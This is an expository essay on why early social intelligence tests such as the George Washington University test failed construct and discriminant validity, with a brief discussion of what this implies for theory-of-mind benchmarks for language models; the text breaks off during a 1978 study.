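# Why early social intelligence tests failed validity, and what that record warns about theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models

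## Social intelligence, theory of mind and what makes a test valid

Psychologists use social intelligence tests to try to measure how well a person understands and deals with other people. The first ones appeared in the United States in the 1920s. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and some read a high score as a sign that a model can reason about people. Both uses need evidence that a test called "social" measures something social. For example, someone may correctly answer a written question about a quarrel between friends mainly because they read well.

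### Social intelligence and theory of mind

In *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), the American psychologist Edward L. Thorndike divided intelligence into three broad abilities. Mechanical intelligence deals with things such as a lathe or a boat. Abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols, and ordinary intelligence tests measure it. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people well and, in Thorndike's phrase, to "act wisely in human relations". He expected a person's levels of the three to differ often enough to matter. For example, the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. He also doubted that social intelligence would be easy to test. A tester could ask a child to pick out the worried lady from a set of photographs, but Thorndike thought most social intelligence appears only when someone has real people to respond to and time to adapt to them.

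Weis and Süß (2005) point out in *Social Intelligence* that this definition has a cognitive part (understanding people) and a behavioural part (acting wisely with them). Most later definitions keep only one. Moss and Hunt defined social intelligence in 1927 as the ability to get along with others, while Wedeck defined it in 1947 as the ability to judge feelings, moods and motives correctly. A test could therefore measure social intelligence well by Wedeck's definition without measuring how well people get along with others.

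"Theory of mind" is a newer and narrower term than "social intelligence". Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were investigating whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, wrote that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can see beliefs or wishes directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. For example, a man at his front door pats one pocket after another. An onlooker concludes that he wants his keys and believes he has them on him, and predicts that he will try his bag next.

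Theory of mind, then, is mainly inference. Social intelligence in Thorndike's sense includes both that kind of inference and conduct. For example, someone can see that a colleague is hurt and still say the wrong thing.

### A story about a marble

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the listener knows is false. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls to act out the version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

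The right answer is the basket, because Sally left the marble there and did not see Anne move it. The typical wrong answer is the box, where the marble really is. A child who points to the box has answered from their own knowledge instead of Sally's belief. The task needs the move because without it, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without considering what Sally believes.

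To guard against simpler explanations of failure, the experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. Every child answered both control questions correctly. The experimenters then repeated the story with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket, to check whether children simply preferred one location. Both times, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered the question about Sally correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was.

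Older children did much better in Wimmer and Perner's 1983 experiment, from which this version derives. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly on both stories, compared with 57 per cent of four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*.

Passing the task takes more than a grasp of belief, however. Bloom and German (2000) note that a child must also follow two characters through a narrative, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. The control questions check memory and only some of the rest. The four autistic children who passed still had, by the terms of their diagnosis, a social impairment. Four is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a child can answer correctly about Sally and still have social difficulties. Baron-Cohen and colleagues call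 theory of mind a crucial component of social skills, but add that social competence must depend on many other factors.

### Correlation, reliability and factors

Most evidence about what a test measures comes from correlations. Thorndike described the idea without mathematics: a person who is notably good at one thing will usually be above average at others, though the correspondence is rough. The correlation coefficient, r, puts a number on the roughness. For each person, take the distance of each of their two scores from the group average, in units of the group's typical spread (the standard deviation). Multiply the two distances, then average the products over all n people:

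r = (1/n) Σ (z₁ × z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are one person's distances from the average on the two tests. If people who score high on one test also score high on the other, and those who score low on one also score low on the other, r approaches 1. If the scores have no straight-line relation, r is near 0. If high scores on one test go with low scores on the other, r is negative.

Squaring r gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other set accounts for. Correlations sound larger than they are, since an r of .70 means 49 per cent shared variance and an r of .30 means 9 per cent.

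Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. A tester can estimate it by giving the test twice or by comparing scores on two halves of it. Chance errors lower reliability and also limit how strongly a test can correlate with any other measure. In classical test theory, the correlation between two tests can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .85 and .80, that limit is about .82. A low correlation between two tests may mean that they measure different things, or only that one of them is unreliable.

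Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, show how a test's correlations with other measures can help bound how much of its variance reflects the intended trait. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance, the part that is not chance error, has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound, which puts creativity's share between 36 and 84 per cent.

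With many tests, the table of correlations soon grows too large to read. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce most of the table. A test that correlates strongly with a factor has a high "loading" on it. The investigator must then interpret what the factor means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all load on one large factor, and concludes that the factor is skill with words. The investigator then finds that a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the tester explains in mime, also loads on it, which casts doubt on that interpretation.

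### What counts as validity

Social intelligence and theory of mind are both constructs, which Cronbach and Meehl define as attributes that psychologists postulate in people and assume are reflected in test performance. Because nobody can observe a construct directly, a tester needs an operational definition, which specifies the tasks and scoring rules that count as measuring it. But the chosen tasks may measure something else. Many early studies defined empathy as how well a judge could predict a briefly observed stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis later showed that the scores depended on traits of the judge that would affect how they saw anyone. For instance, a judge who expects everyone to answer like the average person will often be right without noticing anything about the stranger.

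Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. One source of evidence for it is criterion validity, which a test has if its scores predict an outcome outside the test. An employer may have no interest in block manipulation itself, but may care a great deal about applicants' block scores if they predict job performance. The outcome can be measured later (predictive validity) or at about the same time as the test (concurrent validity).

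Checking test scores against an outcome works well when the outcome is beyond dispute, but for social skill it seldom is. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a fairly easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A supervisor's rating of an employee's tact could rest on an equally small incident. A tester might instead try to establish content validity by showing that the questions fairly sample an agreed range of situations, but social life has no agreed range. Where neither method is adequate, Cronbach and Meehl argue, the tester must state a theory of the construct, use it to predict how scores will relate to other things, and check those predictions. Other people must also accept the theory. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that satisfies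 the second will not satisfy the first.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out a routine for checking two kinds of validity. Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test agrees less with tests of other constructs than with tests of its own. Testers had long looked for convergent validity but often neglected discriminant validity. A new construct is meant to differ from those already in use, so a test that doesn't measure that difference has failed, even if it agrees well with other tests of the same construct. Their classic example of this failure is the George Washington University Social Intelligence Test of the 1920s.

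They also insisted that every score reflects both a trait and a method. Method variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from the form of the test, such as written questions, self-report or ratings by others. Thorndike had seen an example in 1920, when he found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated .63. He thought this was absurdly high and concluded that the raters had let a good general impression of a teacher influence their ratings of separate qualities.

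### Two traits, two methods

To separate trait from method, Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. They call the resulting table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose a company wants a written test of social intelligence and has two candidates, Test P and Test Q. Its staff take both, along with a written test of abstract reasoning. Their workmates rate how well they deal with people and how well they reason.

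| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written social test, taken twice | Trait and method | .85 | .85 |
| Written social test and rated social skill | Trait | .55 | .20 |
| Written reasoning test and rated reasoning | Trait | .50 | .50 |
| Written social test and written reasoning test | Method | .30 | .75 |
| Rated social skill and rated reasoning | Method | .35 | .35 |
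| Written social test and rated reasoning | Neither | .15 | .40 |
| Written reasoning test and rated social skill | Neither | .20 | .20 |

Test P passes. It correlates .55 with rated social skill, which is convergent evidence because a questionnaire and a workmate's opinion have little in common as methods. This correlation is also higher than those between scores that share neither trait nor method (.15 and .20), which is the minimum requirement, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method (.30 and .35), which is a stricter one. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them, but this requires at least three traits.

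Test Q is exactly as reliable as Test P, but it fails as a measure of social skill. It shares 4 per cent of its variance with rated social skill and 56 per cent with the written reasoning test. The .75 correlation between the two written tests is ambiguous on its own, because they might draw on the same ability or merely share a format that suits quick readers. Test Q's .40 correlation with rated reasoning helps to settle this, because workmates' ratings don't depend on a written format. Test Q seems to be largely a second test of reasoning, with questions about social situations.

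Real tables are rarely as clean as Test P's. Campbell and Fiske took one from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlations depended far more on the method than on the trait, and Campbell and Fiske thought this was typical of the field.

The table can also be inconclusive. Another of Campbell and Fiske's examples compares knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each tested in words and in pictures. Scores on all four tests were correlated, and the psychologist Philip Vernon attributed 61 per cent of the systematic variance to one general factor and little more than 11 per cent to the difference in subject matter. The general factor could equally be workshop experience or familiarity with multiple-choice answer sheets, which both forms used.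 Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret it without adding methods and traits that differed more.

Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to make a minimal case for a test's convergent validity. There is no comparable point at which discriminant evidence is sufficient, because it covers only the rival traits that researchers thought to include. A test of social poise might be easy to distinguish from a test of artistic interests but not at all from a test of leadership.

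### From test-takers to models

A benchmark is AI research's counterpart to a psychological test. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A theory-of-mind benchmark might use several hundred stories like Sally's and count the right answers. The phenomenon is a construct, so the validity terms carry over with little change.

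Correlations between tests change when the test-takers are language models rather than people. Each data point is then a model, so one model's scores cannot produce a correlation. Models also differ in size, the number of adjustable values inside them, which has no equivalent in people. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that size predicts scores so strongly that a factor drawn from many benchmarks can be little more than a proxy for it. A correlation of .75 between a social test and a reasoning test suggests some shared ability or format among people, but among models it may owe a good deal to the mix of small and large ones in the sample.

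## The George Washington University test and why it was rejected, 1920–1960

Psychologists set out most of these standards for validity in the 1950s, when the first widely used social intelligence test was about thirty years old. Its makers had tried it on several thousand police cases and a whole student body before they published evidence that it measured social skill.

The psychologist Edward L. Thorndike named social intelligence in 1920. In the 1930s, his son, Robert L. Thorndike, helped discredit the best-known test of it.

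### Edward Thorndike's warning

Edward Thorndike warned from the start that social intelligence would be hard to test. He wrote in *Harper's* that it is easy to see in nurseries, playgrounds, barracks, factories and salesrooms, but hard to capture under the standardized conditions of a testing laboratory. He described its tools as "face, voice, gesture, and mien". A good salesperson, for example, notices that a customer has gone quiet, asks a question instead of continuing to talk about the price, then adjusts to the answer.

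Better-written questions would not remove this difficulty. A printed question can describe a realistic quarrel, but the test-taker reads one description and answers once, without seeing how the people in the quarrel would react.

### What each definition would require of a test

Moss and Hunt, two of the test's makers, defined social intelligence in 1927 as the ability to get along with others. This definition concerns only conduct, so testing it directly would mean watching people deal with colleagues or strangers, or asking those colleagues afterwards. A patient, cheerful person could do well without much insight into anyone.

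Philip Vernon's 1933 definition is broader. According to Weis and Süß, it includes knowledge of social matters, insight into the moods or personality traits of strangers, getting along with others, and ease in society. A quiz could test the knowledge. Insight is harder to test, because the tester needs a stranger for people to judge and an independent record of that stranger's mood. The stranger's own account is the obvious record, but people sometimes misreport their moods. The tester would again have to observe people to measure how well they get along with others and how at ease they are in society.

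Edward Thorndike's definition of social intelligence includes managing people and acting wisely with them. A test of that might have someone calm an angry customer or persuade a reluctant volunteer. The tester would need criteria for wisdom as well as success, since a threat might also persuade the volunteer.

Psychologists have also disagreed about the word "intelligence", which can mean an ability to learn and reason, as in an intelligence quotient, or a body of information, as in the Central Intelligence Agency. They have used "social intelligence" in both senses, as Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000) point out in their handbook chapter *Social Intelligence*. Edward Thorndike meant an ability, while Cantor and Kihlstrom redefined the term in 1987 as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. The choice affects what a wrong answer means. Someone who has just moved to a new country may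 read people quickly and still know little about local manners. A wrong answer about manners would correctly indicate that this person lacks the knowledge, but it would underestimate their ability to read people.

### From police selection to a published test

In October 1925, The Harvard Crimson reported that 1,200 students at George Washington University had just taken a new examination. Fred A. Moss, a professor of psychology there, had designed it to find out which students were good mixers and would get along in the world. Testers had already tried it in several thousand cases when selecting policemen, but never on college students. According to the newspaper, the professors would know at once which students had the qualities that lead to popularity and success.

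The *Crimson* named only Moss, but *Hunt, Thelma Freeman, 1902-1964*, a biography in the archival catalogue SNAC, gives Thelma Hunt a larger part. In that account, Moss, who was Hunt's mentor and the head of the psychology department, encouraged Hunt to develop a test of social intelligence for a doctoral thesis. The two accounts are compatible if Hunt developed what Moss had begun. Katharine Omwake was a third author of the published test.

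The literature gives different dates for the test because they refer to different events. The industrial psychologist Frank Landy, in *History, Her Story*, dates its development to 1926, but the *Crimson* report shows that a version was in use by 1925. The university's Center for Psychological Service published the test in 1927. That year, Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?* analyzed the scores of 7,000 people. Hunt's evaluation, *The Measurement of Social Intelligence*, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1928. A revised form of the test followed in 1930, and its authors were still issuing new editions in 1955.

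### Seven subtests, mostly in words

Like an ordinary intelligence test, the George Washington test combined the scores from several subtests into a total. Kihlstrom and Cantor list seven, though no edition included all of them.

| Subtest | What the test-taker did | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment in Social Situations | Chose a solution to a social problem | All |
| Memory for Names and Faces | Studied photographs, then picked them out of a larger group | All |
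| Observation of Human Behavior | Marked statements about people as true or false | All |
| Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words | Chose which of four states or emotions a quoted remark reflected | All |
| Recognition of Mental States from Facial Expression | Judged a state of mind from a face | Early only |
| Social Information | Answered questions about social matters | Early only |
| Sense of Humor | Chose the best ending for a joke | Later only |

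None of the seven subtests required test-takers to interact with anyone. Moss and Hunt had defined social intelligence as the ability to get along with others, but they tested whether people could recognize, remember or know things about others. Weis and Süß similarly argue that scores depended less on socially intelligent behaviour than on understanding what mattered in a particular social milieu.

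The subtests also mixed the two senses of "intelligence". Choosing the emotion behind a remark required inference, while Social Information, as its name suggests, tested knowledge. Marking general statements about people as true or false could draw on either. So no one could tell from a total score whether someone had reasoned well about people or had read a good deal about them.

The revisions made the test more verbal. They removed the subtest on facial expressions, which left Memory for Names and Faces as the only subtest that used pictures, and it tested memory rather than understanding. Every remaining question about what someone thought or felt was in writing. Of the four tools Edward Thorndike had listed, the revised test kept only the face.

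The *Crimson* printed one question from the 1925 version of the test, about a Harvard graduate who works as the caretaker of a small playground. Students had to underline the most likely description of him: a drunkard or drug addict, unusually fond of children, unable to adjust to a position of responsibility, or a moron. The newspaper did not print the official answer, but it joked that Moss seemed to have a low opinion of Harvard graduates.

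A student can work out a plausible answer by elimination. The degree makes "moron" unlikely. Addiction is possible, but nothing in the description points to it. Someone who was fond of children and had a Harvard degree could have become a teacher, so the remaining answer is the trouble with responsibility. The student is reasoning about a type of person from a one-sentence description, which someone who had never had a successful conversation could do.

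The question also probably has no correct answer. To know what such a caretaker "most likely" is, somebody would have to survey Harvard graduates who look after playgrounds. Without that, the answer key could record only what the test's makers thought of a man who took a job beneath his education. Students who shared that opinion would score higher than students who answered differently because they had met a contented caretaker.

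### Hunt's evidence for the test

According to Kihlstrom and Cantor, Hunt supported the test in 1928 by correlating its scores with adults' occupational status, the number of extracurricular activities college students took part in, and supervisors' ratings of how well employees got along with people. This was a reasonable start, since a test of social skill should predict something outside itself, but each correlation has another plausible explanation.

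High-status occupations usually require more schooling, and schooling helps people do well on written tests. A lawyer might outscore a labourer on the George Washington test because lawyers read for a living. The number of activities a student joins depends partly on free time and how much the student likes company, and it is not a measure of whether the other members liked having the student there.

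Supervisors' ratings come closest to Moss and Hunt's definition, but they are open to the error Edward Thorndike described in 1920, in which a good general impression of someone raises the ratings of separate qualities. A supervisor impressed by a quick, articulate employee may also rate that employee highly on getting along with people. If such employees also do well on the written test, its scores will correlate with the ratings even if the test measures no social skill.

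Partial correlation is one way to check for this. It estimates how closely two measures would still go together among people who are equal on a third. Let S be the social test, R the supervisor's rating and A a test of abstract intelligence:

r(SR, holding A constant) = (r_SR − r_SA × r_RA) / √[(1 − r_SA²)(1 − r_RA²)]

Suppose the social test correlates .40 with the ratings and .54 with the abstract test, and the abstract test correlates .35 with the ratings. Holding the abstract test constant reduces the correlation between the social test and the ratings to .27, and their shared variance from 16 to about 7 per cent. If the abstract test instead correlates .60 with the ratings, the partial correlation is only .11 and the shared variance about 1 per cent. A correlation of .40 could therefore be modest evidence of a social ability or almost none, depending on how strongly the ratings reflect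 abstract intelligence.

Only the .54 in this example is a real figure. Hunt found this correlation between total scores on the George Washington test and on the university's Mental Alertness Test, an early intelligence test.

### How large the overlap was

Critics immediately focused on that correlation of .54, which corresponds to 29 per cent shared variance. Weis and Süß report that later studies found correlations with verbal intelligence of up to .70, or 49 per cent shared variance.

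Because of chance errors in both tests, these figures somewhat understate the overlap. Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how reliable the tests are:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The George Washington test was fairly reliable. Scores on its odd-numbered and even-numbered questions correlated at .88, and the scores of people who took it twice correlated at .89. The table uses .88 for this test. The table's last column also assumes a reliability of .90 for the intelligence test, which is plausible for a long written test but was not reported.

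| Observed correlation | Shared variance | Corrected for the social test's errors | Corrected for both tests' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| .54 | 29% | .58 (33%) | .61 (37%) |
| .70 | 49% | .75 (56%) | .79 (62%) |

Hunt's figure is weaker evidence against the George Washington test than its reputation suggests. Even after both corrections, 63 per cent of the variance in the two tests is unshared. The common complaint that scores on the George Washington test could hardly be told apart from verbal intelligence fits the later correlations much better, though even these reach only .70 at most.

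A correlation of this kind cannot show whether the part of the score not shared with an intelligence test reflects social skill. That part could come, for example, from remembering faces, which a general intelligence test may not cover, from knowing the manners of a particular class, or from agreeing with the test's makers about Harvard graduates.

There is also reason to expect written social questions to overlap with intelligence tests in particular. Weis and Süß cite Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer (1996), who argued that social tasks draw more on academic ability when they are highly structured, when the material is unfamiliar, and when it conflicts with what people expect. The caretaker question is highly structured because it has four fixed answers, and it depends on a surprise, since few people expect a Harvard graduate to have that job. Weis and Süß add that written language itself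 makes social material unfamiliar, because it presents one piece at a time what people normally see and hear together. For example, a reader has to work out that a remark is sarcastic without the speaker's voice, which would make it easy to recognize.

### Looking for a social factor

A correlation between total scores can miss a real social ability if only some of the subtests measure it, because the others dilute it in the total. Factor analysis can check for this by examining how the subtests correlate with one another.

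In 1936 Robert L. Thorndike, then at George Washington University, published *Factor Analysis of Social and Abstract Intelligence*, which analysed the subtests of the George Washington test together with those of the Mental Alertness Test. If social intelligence were a separate ability, the social subtests should correlate more strongly with one another than their shared dependence on general intelligence can explain.

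In the simplest case, the correlation that a general factor produces between two subtests is the product of their loadings on it. If Judgment in Social Situations has a loading of .60 and Sense of Humor has a loading of .50, the general factor alone would make them correlate .30. If their actual correlation is .50, something else also connects them, possibly social ability. If it is .30, the general factor explains all of it and no social factor is needed.

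Robert Thorndike's result favoured the critics. As Kihlstrom and Cantor describe it, the social subtests loaded highly on the same general factor as the subtests of the intelligence test. That factor may have reflected skill with written tests as well as reasoning, since both tests were printed and came from the same university. Either way, the result counted against the George Washington test, which was supposed to measure social intelligence.

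In 1937, Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the field in *An Evaluation of the Attempts to Measure Social Intelligence*. They concluded that the George Washington test depended so heavily on the ability to work with words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence swamped any differences in social intelligence. This criticism of the test leaves open the possibility that people do differ in social intelligence.

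Herbert Woodrow's 1939 study included the George Washington test in a much larger battery of 52 tests. A large battery is a more thorough check because it can separate abilities that a small one would lump together, such as memory and vocabulary if a subtest draws on both. Woodrow found no separate factor of social intelligence.

His study still could not rule out such an ability, because factor analysis can find only dimensions that the chosen tests draw on. If test-takers answer every social question by reading carefully and reasoning about the options, their scores will not reveal a talent for calming an angry customer. The analyses of the 1930s do show that the George Washington subtests had little in common beyond what they shared with ordinary mental tests.

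### Weak agreement with other social measures

The George Washington test did not agree well with other measures of social skill, which made its overlap with intelligence a more serious problem. By 1936, critics were already objecting to its low correlations with other tests, as Robert Thorndike noted at the start of his paper. Weis and Süß reviewed the later studies and found no evidence of convergent validity.

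In 1995, Wong and colleagues gave college students two subtests from the George Washington University test, Judgment in Social Situations and Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words. In one of their two studies, the subtests correlated .34 with each other and, on average, .34 with tests of academic intelligence, so they were no more closely related to each other than to tests of a different ability. The correlations with academic intelligence were highest for verbal tests.

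In their other study, Wong and colleagues compared Judgment in Social Situations with three of the tests that J. P. Guilford's group built in the 1960s. It correlated .04 with a test of grouping facial expressions, .12 with a test of completing cartoons, and .20 with a test of what a remark means when different people say it. Only the last of the three is a written test, like Judgment in Social Situations, so the shared format may account for some of that weak correlation.

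Unreliability could have lowered all three figures, since short subtests tend to be less consistent than a whole test. But correcting for it has limited effect on correlations this small. If both tests in a pair had a reliability of only .50, the correction would double the observed value, raising .20 to .40, which is noticeable agreement, but .04 to only .08, which is not.

Low agreement with another measure counts against a test only if the two ought to agree, and psychologists argued about which measures ought to agree with tests of social intelligence. Kihlstrom and Cantor describe an early dispute over whether social intelligence should correlate with sociability or extraversion. Under Moss and Hunt's definition, it arguably should, because people who enjoy company get more practice at getting along. If social intelligence means understanding others, there is no strong reason to expect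 a correlation, since a shy person may be a good judge of character. The test's makers had defined social intelligence in terms of conduct but measured mainly understanding and knowledge, so they could not easily settle the dispute by appealing to their definition or to the test's content.

None of these objections involved self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability. The makers of the George Washington test decided which answers were right, so a confident test-taker who underlined a wrong one still lost the mark. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term "self-efficacy" only in 1977. Confounding with self-efficacy is a problem for later self-report questionnaires, in which people rate their own social skill.

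### Should an intelligence correlate with other intelligences?

Defenders of the test had one good reply to the complaint about overlap, which was that mental abilities are generally correlated, as Edward Thorndike had expected. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, for example, though vocabulary and arithmetic are different abilities. If social intelligence is a form of intelligence, it should correlate with abstract intelligence too.

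Some researchers, such as Austin and Saklofske (2005), go further and require any new intelligence to correlate positively with the established ones. Henry, Sternberg and Grigorenko (2005) disagree, because they think several kinds of intelligence need not all belong under one general factor. But even on their view, a positive correlation does not disqualify a new intelligence.

The reply works against anyone who rejects the test because of Hunt's .54 correlation alone, but it does not explain the test's other correlations. Vocabulary tests correlate with arithmetic tests, but vocabulary is treated as a separate ability because vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other. The George Washington test lacked this advantage, since its total score correlated at .54 or more with intelligence tests but poorly with other social measures. This comparison was central when Campbell and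 Fiske made the test their classic example of failed discriminant validity in 1959.

The George Washington test's low agreement with other social tests could be the fault of those tests, since the early tests of sociability and social judgment had problems of their own. But if no other social test is good enough to confirm the George Washington test, the remaining evidence for it comes from occupations, student activities and supervisors' ratings, all of which abstract intelligence might help to explain.

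### Three verdicts

David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used intelligence scales for adults, thought social intelligence was not a separate ability. In 1958 he wrote that it is just general intelligence applied to social situations. In his Picture Arrangement subtest, people put jumbled pictures in order to tell a story, often about a social situation. Kihlstrom and Cantor note that this could be used to measure social understanding, but Wechsler considered it a measure of general intelligence.

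Wechsler's view explains the correlations and factor analyses well. It explains Edward Thorndike's example of the excellent mechanic who fails as a foreman less easily, though Wechsler could answer that the mechanic lacks interest or experience, not a special ability. Results from the George Washington test cannot show which man was right. Its scores would follow general intelligence if Wechsler was right and there was no separate social ability to measure, but they would also do so if Edward Thorndike was right, because the questions mostly tested reading and reasoning.

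Lee Cronbach concluded in 1960 that, after fifty years of intermittent investigation, social intelligence was still undefined and unmeasured. He was as critical of the research as Wechsler, but his conclusion did not rule out a separate social ability. The record of the George Washington test supports Cronbach's conclusion better than Wechsler's.

Landy, writing in the 2000s, was the harshest of the three. He dismissed most of the work done between 1920 and the early 1960s as a "largely mindless" hunt for anything that correlated with the George Washington test, which he thought badly conceived despite its popularity. His criticism is partly fair. Researchers compared scores on the test with ratings of social traits in 1937 and with a personality inventory in 1948. Without an agreed theory of what the scores should relate to, such studies could add correlations but could hardly confirm or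 refute anything. But his description is unfair to Robert Thorndike, Stein and Woodrow, who asked a definite question and found evidence against the test.

According to Landy, most serious specialists in testing, including Robert Thorndike, Cronbach, Wechsler and Anne Anastasi, had dismissed social intelligence by 1960. But testers kept giving the George Washington test into the early 1960s. Guilford had not dismissed social intelligence, and by then his group was trying to measure it mainly with pictures.

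## Attempts to separate social from general intelligence, 1965–2005

J. P. Guilford expected to find social abilities because his theory of intelligence included them. The theory classified mental tasks by five kinds of operation (such as understanding and remembering), four kinds of content and six forms of answer, which Guilford called products. Multiplying these gives 120 abilities. Thirty of them involve "behavioural" content, meaning other people's thoughts, feelings and intentions. Guilford added this category in 1958 to accommodate what Edward Thorndike and others had written about social intelligence. It was purely hypothetical at first, as Chan (1968) notes in *Cognitive Behavioural Products of the Structure of Intellect Model*.

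### Six factors from faces and cartoons

O'Sullivan, Guilford and deMille (1965) looked for the six of the 30 abilities that involve understanding behaviour. They gave 306 high school students 23 social tests, most of which used pictures instead of words. In Expression Grouping, for example, the student sees three faces and picks a fourth that belongs with them. In Missing Cartoons, the student fills a gap in a comic strip. Each predicted ability had at least three tests with different materials, so that a factor could not simply reflect skill with one kind of material, such as photographs.

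The researchers also included tests of abilities that psychologists already knew well. If Expression Grouping measured spatial skill, for example, it would load on the same factor as the spatial tests. The analysis instead produced six behavioural factors that matched the predictions and were distinct from the other abilities. Herbert Woodrow had found no social factor in 1939, using a battery that included the George Washington test. Questions that relied mostly on pictures seemed to have isolated social abilities, which mostly written questions had failed to do.

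In factor analysis, investigators can choose how to position the factors, a step called rotation, and Guilford positioned them so that they did not correlate with one another. Followers of Charles Spearman, who held that one general factor runs through all mental tests, objected that rotation could make this factor disappear. Guilford had tested this objection in the 1940s. He invented two sets of loadings that each contained a general factor, then gave students in training only the resulting correlations to analyse. According to Chan, the students found the general factor every time. This is good evidence that rotation does not always hide a general factor, but two invented cases are too few to rule out that it sometimes does.

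The choice of students may have mattered more. All were eleventh graders, and people of the same age and schooling tend to differ less in general ability than the population does. A narrower range of general ability weakens its correlation with social scores, so the two seem more independent than they are. O'Sullivan suggested repeating the work with a more varied group. Chan gave six of the tests to eighth graders in Quebec and again found a social dimension, but a less distinct one.

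### Later results with the same tests

Shanley, Walker and Foley (1971) found substantial correlations between IQ and scores on the Guilford group's tests. They conceded that the correlations were too low to support David Wechsler's view that social intelligence is only general intelligence applied to social situations.

Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton (1991) used the Four Factor Test of Social Intelligence, a shorter battery that O'Sullivan and Guilford had published in 1976. It kept three picture tests and one written test, Social Translations. In one sample question, a parent tells a child, "I don't think so," and the test-taker must choose the pair of people between whom the remark would mean something different: teacher to student, student to teacher, or student to student. This is close to solving a verbal analogy, because the test-taker can compare each pair with the parent and child.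 A teacher has authority over a student much as a parent has over a child, which rules out that pair. Student to teacher is the most likely answer because it reverses the authority.

The table gives the correlations Riggio and colleagues found, as Weis (2008) lists them in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*. The last column gives two reliability estimates for each subtest from other research.

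| Subtest | Material | Correlation with verbal ability | Correlation with figural ability | Reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression Grouping | Faces | .19 to .29 | .19 | .20 and .62 |
| Cartoon Prediction | Cartoons | .23 to .33 | .23 | .46 and .79 |
| Missing Cartoons | Cartoons | .21 to .45 | .39 | .57 and .77 |
| Social Translations | Written remarks | .43 to .52 | .30 | .71 and .86 |

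Social Translations, the written subtest, correlated most strongly with verbal ability, but it was also the most reliable. Correcting the correlations for chance error in the social tests leaves a clear gap if the higher reliability estimates are used (.46 to .56 for Social Translations, .24 to .37 for Expression Grouping). With the lower estimates, the gap nearly disappears (.51 to .62 and .42 to .65). Expression Grouping may therefore have looked more independent of verbal ability partly because its scores contained more chance error.

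The four subtests correlated about as strongly with verbal ability as with one another (.28 to .44). In a factor analysis, they loaded on the same factor as a vocabulary test. They barely correlated with people's descriptions of their own social skills (.09 to .19).

The answer key was a further problem. *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence* (Hoepfner, 1973) described the tests as "situation free", meaning that the pictures came without a background story. A panel of experts agreed on the correct answers. The German psychologist Paul Probst objected in 1982 that a face or gesture has no definite meaning without its situation, so experts could agree only on which answer was most plausible. For example, a tight smile could show embarrassment at a party and anger in a courtroom. The George Washington test had the same problem with its question about the Harvard caretaker, and replacing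 words with pictures did not remove it.

The research had largely stopped by the early 1970s, to the surprise of Landy, who thought it promising.

### Written tests against interviews

Daniel Keating (1978) compared three written tests of social intelligence with three tests of academic intelligence (another name for abstract intelligence). One of the social tests, the Chapin Social Insight Test, describes a social problem and asks for the most intelligent explanation or solution. On average, the social tests correlated less with one another than with the academic tests. The factor analysis also showed no coherent social factor. Chance error probably doesn't explain these results, at least for the Chapin test, which had a reliability of .84 in Keating's study.

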